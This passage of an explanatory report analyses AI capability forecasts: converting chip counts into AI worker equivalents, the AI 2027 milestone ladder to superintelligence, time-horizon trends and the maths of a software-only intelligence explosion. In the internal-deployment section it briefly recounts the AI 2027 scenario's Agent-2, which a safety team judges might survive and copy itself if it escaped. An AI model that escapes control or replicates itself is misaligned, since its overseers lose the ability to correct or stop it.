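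A thousand of these chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at once. To produce one token for every conversation it is running, a chip must read 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second, so each copy runs at 45 tokens a second. The company could instead spread each model over ten chips and give it only ten conversations. It would then have 1,000 copies, each running 30 times faster at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output would be about 15 times lower.

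Dean picks a point between these extremes. In early 2027, the leading company uses 6 percent of its compute to run automated researchers, enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or around 20 times human thinking speed. In the scenario itself, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies in March 2027, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Before adjusting for quality, the two estimates match, since 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed and 200,000 at 30 times both do the thinking of 6 million people. But in the scenario four copies count as one top coder, which reduces the 6 million to 1.5 million. Aschenbrenner's calculation has no such quality adjustment.

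The numbers for the end of 2027 are less consistent. Dean's summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, while the detailed table gives 600,000 at 430 tokens a second. Dean's figures imply that people think at 10 words a second, so 430 tokens a second is only about 32 times human speed. The workforce in the summary therefore does more than twice as much thinking as the one in the table.

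### Four conversions for the same chips

Aschenbrenner, Epoch AI and Dean make different assumptions about chips, models and dates, which hides how much of the gap between their answers comes from the human side. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, 19 trillion tokens or 10²⁵ operations a day, make a fairer test:

| What stands for one person | Workers running day and night | Workers in eight-hour days |
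|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 130 million | 400 million |
| 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day (Epoch AI) | 26 million | 80 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day (METR's tasks) | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (the brain) | 116,000 | 350,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000, for the same chips on the same day.

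The brain method assumes that an AI worker needs as many operations a second as a human brain, estimated here at 10¹⁵, and doesn't use tokens. Epoch AI mentions the result, 116,000 workers, for comparison. It rounds this to 100,000 and says that it is "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate. That can't be right for its median of 7 million, which is only about 60 times 116,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 58 million, so Epoch AI may have meant a figure closer to the 80 million from its thinking rate.

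The brain method gives a low count because it allows each worker far more computation. If a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, which is Epoch AI's rate, 10¹⁵ operations a second is more than 10¹⁴ operations per token. GPT-5 uses perhaps 200 to 1,200 times fewer. So someone who prefers the brain method, as Erdil does for his later dates, is in effect assuming that replacing a person will take much more computation per token than GPT-5 uses. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and raising the estimate tenfold cuts the number of workers to a tenth.

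METR's tasks are the best basis for a conversion because they relate tokens to finished work, while the thinking rates relate tokens only to words going through someone's head. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses costs from the same METR research and gets a similar answer. About $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labor, or roughly $6 per hour of labor. Renting an H100 for an hour costs twice that, so each H100 does the work of two experts while it runs. OpenAI's 480,000 chips would therefore match just under 1 million experts working around the clock, or 2.9 million working eight-hour days, which is near the bottom of the METR range.

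Aschenbrenner's conversion from chips to workers looks worst in hindsight. He expected the world's chips to produce 24 trillion tokens a day in 2027. By late 2025, OpenAI alone was producing perhaps 19 trillion a day with far fewer chips, because each token took much less compute. Counting 100 tokens a minute as one human-equivalent, OpenAI already had more than the 100 million he forecast for 2027. Yet nobody thinks its models were doing the work of 100 million researchers, or even 100 million interns. His token forecast was, if anything, too low, but he greatly overestimated how much work each token would produce.

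### Chips and prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if a chip takes three months to install, or 12 million if it takes six. In April 2025, Dean projected a stock of 18 million for the end of that year, so this part of AI 2027 has held up well. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, but it has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

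The companies with the strongest models use less than half of these chips. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to people running models with public weights, and to systems such as the ones that choose what appears in a social media feed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent interval |
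|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running models for users. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, almost twice the 480,000 in Epoch AI's October calculation. With the other inputs unchanged, the median count for OpenAI rises from 7 million to about 13 million workers.

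The figure should be much higher by now. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power again over the year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100-equivalents this month and, on the same assumptions, around 50 million AI workers. Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100-equivalents equal about 10 million H100s. A single company could plausibly have that many in 2027, so his chip forecast no longer looks extravagant.

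New chips also run agents better than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents therefore misses much of the increase in possible workers.

The price of a given level of performance has changed even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to score 75 percent on a hard science exam. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

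Multiplying a 13-fold fall in price by a threefold rise in chips would be double counting, since cheaper computing accounts for some, though probably little, of the fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, which suggests that most of the gain comes from better models and software.

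caseymilkweed estimated that the world's chips at the end of 2024 could supply 8 million hours of expert work every hour, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers, and called this roughly 1 percent. People don't work around the clock, so 3 percent is closer. If running costs fell tenfold a year, the 1 percent would grow to 10 percent in 2026 and 100 percent in 2027. Prices have fallen at least that fast so far. But Roodman's price is for a fixed level of ability, so the billion AI workers of 2027 could do only what early-2025 models could do. Companies that want the best model available have to pay for a larger one or for longer reasoning, and their costs have not fallen nearly as quickly.

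In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could build. They multiply this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, at least 11 times the figure for the most capable models.

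Li and Bye count hours, so an agent that makes no progress in an hour counts as much as one that finishes the job. They note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies, but they don't adjust for either. Their estimate of how many agents could be running is therefore only a loose guide to how much work would get done.

There may not be enough demand to employ that many AI workers. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 percent of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. For now, though, supply is short. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the hourly price of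 renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent between January and May. Such a rise also distorts Aschenbrenner's price-based estimate of the number of workers. If chips cost 30 percent more to rent and token prices stay the same, his formula gives 30 percent more workers, even though the chips can do no more work than before.

### Why the count covers only what AI can already do

Tokens have become a worse measure of work as agents have spread. An agent repeatedly sends its model the same files, instructions and earlier steps, and the model has to process them each time. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, against 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens were repeated text.

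In RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks that caseymilkweed cites, agents read about 29 million tokens during an eight-hour run and wrote about 500,000. An agent's working day is therefore about twice Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens if only the tokens it writes are counted, and more than 100 times that figure if the tokens it reads are included. A forecaster who divides a company's total token traffic by a human thinking rate will get a huge number of workers, because most of that traffic is agents rereading text they have already processed. The most important variable here is the number of tokens per unit of useful work, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured.

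Even a good measurement would apply only to some tasks. METR's conversion divides the tokens a model used by the hours a person would have needed, which makes sense only if the model finished the task. If the model fails no matter how long it runs, no number of tokens equals an hour of human work, and more chips don't help. Epoch AI says its 7 million workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because current AI can't do everything those people do. The figure means that the 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI used for running models could do about as much work as 7 million people if they were given only tasks GPT-5 could already do.

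Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. Seven million AI workers would equal less than 1% of the global workforce, but the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people. Forecasters therefore care a lot about whether the AI copies can do research.

The rate will also change as models improve, though not necessarily toward more workers per chip. A model that has just become able to do a harder kind of task may succeed only by trying many approaches and checking them at length. Its first worker-equivalents at that task could therefore take a great deal of compute, even while older kinds of work take less every month. Epoch AI expects its method to become more meaningful as AI takes on more tasks, and then to give a lower bound on the economic effect, since AI will also do things that no person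 can.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the organization in November 2026. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A company with enough chips could run millions of copies of either leading model, and for parts of those jobs that might be as good as having millions of people, but the company could not yet hand over a whole job.

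## Milestone ladders from automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project expects programming at AI companies to be the first whole job that AI takes over. Its forecasts follow a series of milestones from there to superintelligence, most of them about the work of people who build AI. An automated remote worker for other firms appears partway through, mostly as a by-product.

### What each milestone requires

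AI 2027 has four milestones. The AI Futures Project dates them as follows in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
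| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the superhuman coder more exactly. With 5 percent of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have to run 3,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, which a superhuman AI researcher also needs.

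The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps this order but makes the first milestone easier to reach. The AI Futures Project replaces the superhuman coder with an automated coder, which only has to match the company's human programmers. An AI meets this standard if the company could dismiss all its programmers, run the AI on 5 percent of its compute, and still code as fast as it would with the programmers and no AI. The superhuman AI researcher now needs the research taste of the best human researcher, but no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people it replaces.

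The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one, measured in standard deviations of ability. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9 above the median. Superintelligence requires a similar gap at virtually every cognitive task. The definition is precise but would be hard to check, because nobody has measured research ability on such a scale.

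Between these two milestones, the model adds top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI that could automate 95 percent of US remote jobs. It is the milestone in the series closest to full automation of remote work.

### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to date the first milestone. The simpler one extends a trend METR reported in March 2025. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. Lifland and Jurkovic used 80 percent because they wanted more reliable work. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes.

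They then had to choose the time horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. They estimated six months for real work, measured by how long the best people take. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR did not time only the best people, so Lifland raised the requirement to 10 years on those tasks. His 80 percent confidence interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half.

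They still had to choose how fast the horizon would grow. It had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and they settled on 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45 percent chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that growth would slow down.

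With Lifland's central numbers and 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 15 minutes to 10 years takes a little over 16 doublings. The rest of the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a 10-year horizon | 73 months | 37 months |
| Become 30 times faster and cheaper than people | 4 months more | 4 months more |
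| Allow for unreleased models being ahead | 1 month less | 1 month less |
| Date, counting from March 2025 | July 2031 | July 2028 |
| Date in the authors' own model | September 2028 | January 2027 |

The dates in the bottom row are earlier mainly because the model assumes that AI will speed up AI research before it can do all the coding. This assumption cuts the wait nearly in half in both columns. The AI Futures Project measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research advances with AI than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

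The other method starts with RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic's extrapolation had models matching the best human performance on it in 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates:

| What the model must still be able to do | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
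|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of half a million lines | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Do the specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 13.5 |
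| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's estimates add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, before any speedup from AI. The two disagree most about how much harder it is to work without clear feedback, which a test with automatic scoring can't settle. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for time horizons and costs than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously.

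After allowing for factors outside both methods, Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. The scenario's date, March 2027, was earlier than all three. The AI Futures Project later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year at the time of publication, and that its medians were somewhat later.

### A curve that reaches infinity

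In June 2025 the blogger titotal published the best-known technical critique of this forecast, focusing on its superexponential curve. If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs.

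This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how good AI is now. If the best model in March 2025 could handle only one-second tasks, rather than 15-minute ones, it would need almost ten more doublings to reach a 10-year horizon, but on this curve it would get there only about five months later. The forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and in 2025 the evidence for that shape was a recent speedup observed in few models.

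Lifland's main argument for the curve is conceptual. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he reasons that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon. He also thinks a worker who can finish a 100-year project needs few new skills to finish a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

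Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes when the curve should bend. Lifland says he chose the original model's 10 percent figure because it seemed roughly right, and the model had no range of uncertainty around it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and get a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a better trend to extend.

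The later model has the same weakness. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the setting for how quickly the doublings shorten could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo tried a constant doubling time and left his other settings unchanged, it delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, he got 2030.

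The authors had begun correcting the original forecast before the critique. In May 2025, Lifland changed the forecast in response to feedback, moving his median from 2027 to 2029 on the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 on the other method. In July, the project reported updates that moved the median a year and a half later. In December, it replaced a graph on the AI 2027 website because the original curve had not come from a run of the timelines model.

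Lifland and Jurkovic also found a bug in how their code calculated the multiplier between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. For a multiplier that started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, they had intended a value of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this moved their median by about nine months.

### From coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland dated the later milestones by first estimating how long people alone would take to get from each one to the next. They imagined that OpenBrain had just built a superhuman coder but could not use it for research, so its existing staff had to reach the next milestone unaided. They then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier.

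In the same AXRP interview, Lifland works through the first step from memory. People would need about three years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher, but the superhuman coder makes research about five times as fast, so the step would take about 0.6 years, or just over seven months.

The multiplier also rises, and in the scenario OpenBrain's reaches 25 by August 2027. If it grew from 5 to 25 at a constant percentage rate, the three years of work would take less than four months. The scenario's five-month gap, from March to August, lies between these results.

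The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Lifland and his colleagues based the multipliers on their own rough calculations and on surveys, which asked, for example, how much better an AI company's best researchers are than its median ones, and how much slower research would be with a tenth of the compute for experiments. The three years came from even rougher guesses. Lifland considers these guesses the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask people for such an estimate.

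A multiplier also compares two speeds at the same moment, so a high one doesn't guarantee that rapid progress will last. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. If human researchers halve that cost every year, a multiplier of 100 would mean halving it every 3.65 days. But after perhaps five to ten halvings, researchers would run out of improvements to find, and progress would level off within weeks or months.

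### The cheap remote worker

In AI 2027, AI acts somewhat like an employee long before July 2027. In early 2026, Agent-1 resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and by the end of the year AI has begun to take some jobs. But OpenBrain designs its best models to speed up its own research and keeps them to itself. It releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of its superhuman coder Agent-3, in July 2027 because other American companies have released models that approach the capability of those it had in January.

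In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than OpenBrain's typical employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and startups promise to disrupt nearly every white-collar profession. The scenario reverses Aschenbrenner's order by putting automated research before the remote worker, and when other firms get their remote worker depends on competition as well as the AI's ability.

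The scenario doesn't specify how good Agent-3-mini is at jobs outside AI research. One reader doubted that most people would pay for the best models, which might cost thousands of dollars a month. An author replied that fairly capable models would be cheap by then. He thought Agent-3-mini would probably be about as good as the median employee at other remote jobs, or worse, but still quite capable.

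Another reader considered this too generous. Current models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a company that concentrated on AI research might build a model that outperformed the company's own staff but could replace almost nobody in other fields.

That objection is hard to answer from the forecasts because they don't measure ability at other jobs. The AI Futures Model simulates progress in AI research, then converts it into general ability using a translation the project calls very rough. Its date for TED-AI therefore depends on the assumption that skill at AI research carries over to law, accounting and the rest of remote work.

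### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

With Lifland's middle settings, the original time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The AI Futures Model put the same milestone in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the five-year difference down like this:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
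| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Treating compute for experiments as a limit on progress | About 1 year later |

The shift is a little over three years when measured against September 2028, the original model's result for a constant doubling time, so the project describes it as three to five years.

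The biggest correction was to the assumption that had cut the wait nearly in half. The original model assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate at which algorithms improved. This ignored diminishing returns, since researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements sooner. The bug in the multiplier added to the error.

Only 0.6 years of the shift came from AI progressing more slowly than Lifland had expected, as measured by growth in the 80 percent time horizon. The benchmark-based version of the original forecast gave December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the forecast to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

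The new model also changed the takeoff forecast. The original assumed that the company got no more chips and that each doubling of the multiplier took about 70 percent as long as the one before, which makes growth explosive. The new model includes growth in compute and traces the feedback through research taste, because faster coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips delays experiments. Lifland says that even unlimited coding labor would speed up research only about 15-fold.

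The feedback depends on two quantities, M and β. Suppose a company makes its algorithms ten times as efficient. The AI it can then build has better research taste, so the company learns more from each experiment, and its research effort rises by M orders of magnitude. But good ideas become harder to find, so the next tenfold improvement requires β orders of magnitude more accumulated research. If M is greater than β, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even without more chips.

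In Lifland's median case, M is less than β, so each doubling of the speedup would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of his simulations. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing, but they do so more slowly.

Modest disagreements about how quickly AI's taste improves have large effects on the time from automated coder to superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo sets this parameter to 3.0 and Lifland sets it to 2.1. Using Lifland's number in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from 1 year to 1.75 years.

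### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

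The project also compared its scenario with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated 70 to 90 percent.

That month the AI Futures Project began to rely less on time horizons. It conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added one method that extrapolates AI company revenue and another that extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It prefers the coding uplift method.

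The uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubled every 5 months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model's three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

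Less than three months later, the project's forecasts changed far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

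All of the update's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The date for the superhuman AI researcher varies by method. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

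METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecast, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

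Ten days after the project's update, METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models now at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is fast but well short of the AI 2027 scenario, which suggested that by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. At the current pace, public models would by then succeed only half the time on tasks that take about 58 hours.

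A horizon of one working year, which Kokotajlo has required since April, is just over six doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach it around the end of September 2028, or later if they have to succeed 80 percent of the time. Unreleased models may be ahead, and further acceleration would bring the date forward. Still, simply extending the trend that AI 2027 used for its first milestone now gives a later date than the scenario's authors do. Their earlier dates are based mainly on estimates of how much AI is speeding up research.

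### What a time horizon leaves out

A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. An employer would also care about the half that it fails. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50 percent success but only 15 minutes at 80 percent. If someone has to check every result to find the failures, the model saves much less labor than one might expect from its horizon.

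Estimates for the best models have also been imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's earlier set had few very long tasks, and that METR often guessed how long those would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which seemed much too low by March. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to that forecast, though the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

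The human side of the measurement also has problems, because METR bases a task's length on the people who succeeded at it. Filan points out that if only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person takes an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completed such tasks 30 percent of the time would have a 50 percent horizon of less than an hour, even though it was far better at them than almost anyone. Kokotajlo adds that METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled people doing them, so an hour may not be a consistent unit across the scale.

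The greater difficulty for forecasts about jobs is that the tasks METR can score are largely software tasks with checkable results, which suit reinforcement learning. Employees also have to decide what is worth doing, often without a test to check their work against and with colleagues who want different things. Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps covers some of this for programmers, but nobody has made a similar list for the hundreds of other remote occupations.

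METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers rated none of the results useful. Designing such tests is a large part of the researchers' own job, which they do at a computer.

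## Automating research inside AI companies before the wider economy

Most firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, but an AI company can start using its own model as soon as the model works. Its researchers already work on computers, and they know better than any customer what the model can do. A company's use of its own AI systems for its own work, including before any public release, is usually called internal deployment. It allows forecasts to give early dates without assuming that the wider economy has adopted AI. If AI can do AI research, progress could speed up while most offices work as before.

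Aschenbrenner responds to people who doubt that AI will soon do everything. He grants that robotics is hard and that biology needs laboratory work, but argues that AI companies don't have to automate those things, "just AI research".

In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional company called OpenBrain plans from the start to automate AI research first. It builds Agent-1 to be especially good at this work, and by early 2026 the model makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Later versions of Agent-1 double the original pace, and Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, triples it. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, both because its safety team has found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped and because the company would rather concentrate on its own research. Only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and security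 staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies know what it can do.

By March 2027, three huge data centers run copies of Agent-2 day and night to produce training data, and another two keep updating its weights. Running AI assistants for the company's own researchers has also become a major use of its chips, leaving fewer for customers.

A real company could shift compute from customers to research only up to a point. OpenAI already used about half of its compute for research in 2025, so turning every customer away would only have doubled that amount, and the company would have lost the income that pays for more chips. For the acceleration to continue, most of it has to come from better software.

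### When better software is enough

Suppose a company has automated all of its research and can't get more chips. When it improves its software, the same chips can run more automated researchers, or better ones, so its research effort goes up. But it has also used up one of the easier improvements, and the next one will take more work. A software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips, requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

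More exactly, each doubling of the research effort that the company has put in so far must improve the software enough to more than double the effort its chips can supply. If *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past effort doubles, the condition is:

**r > 1**

If *r* is 1.5, the company needs about 1.59 times as much accumulated research as before to double the efficiency of its software. But its chips now supply research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only 79 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take nine and a half months and the one after that seven and a half. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, though real software would run into physical limits well before then. If *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the last, so progress continues but slows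 down. The comparison between M and β in the AI Futures Model is a version of the same test.

This assumes that the company needs chips only to run its automated researchers. It also needs chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't give it more chips.

### Too many researchers for the chips

Economists often handle this kind of shortage with a Cobb-Douglas function, which in this case looks like:

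**research effort = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)**

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and a company that doubles its labor without adding experiment compute raises its research effort by only 41 percent. With a hundred times as much labor and the same compute, research is ten times as fast.

The condition for an explosion then becomes r × a > 1. With an *a* of 0.5, each doubling of research effort has to double software efficiency more than twice. The table gives the time that each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the one before:

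| Value of r | Only labor matters (a = 1) | Labor and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26 percent longer | 78 percent longer |
| 1.5 | 21 percent shorter | 12 percent longer |
| 3 | 37 percent shorter | 11 percent shorter |

In the middle row, whether there is an explosion depends only on the weight of experiments. Nobody has measured that weight well, so two people can agree about how fast software improves and still disagree completely about takeoff. Erdil thinks a software-only explosion is unlikely. The formula underestimates the potential for an explosion if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, since the company can then run more experiments on the same chips.

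In AI 2027, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 1.5 million of the best human coders working at normal speed, but the scenario assumes they make algorithmic progress only 4 times faster. If OpenBrain had 3,000 human staff, its labor would have grown about 500-fold, and the formula with equal weights would give a speedup of 22 times. The scenario's figure is much lower because the copies add coding labor but lack research taste, which has been hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce.

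James Bradbury, an AI researcher, offered Aschenbrenner universities as a real-world example of the problem. They have many AI researchers but very few chips, and they contribute little to progress at the frontier. If labor mattered as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, academics should be contributing more.

Aschenbrenner agrees that experiment compute is probably the most important bottleneck, but he finds it hard to believe that automated researchers couldn't get ten times as much out of each chip. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Testing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight GPUs and a few days. He expected that by 2027 a "small" experiment would mean training a model the size of GPT-4, and that a company could run 100,000 of these a year. Automated researchers could also spend the equivalent of years preparing each experiment,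 so fewer would fail because of bugs. One of their first achievements would be to reduce the compute needed to run models, which would leave more for experiments.

These answers are decent, and the comparison with universities isn't entirely fair, because academics also lack the companies' code, unpublished results and strongest models. But the factor of ten was a guess that nobody could check when Aschenbrenner made it in 2024, because AI did so little of the research at any company.

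### What METR found at Anthropic

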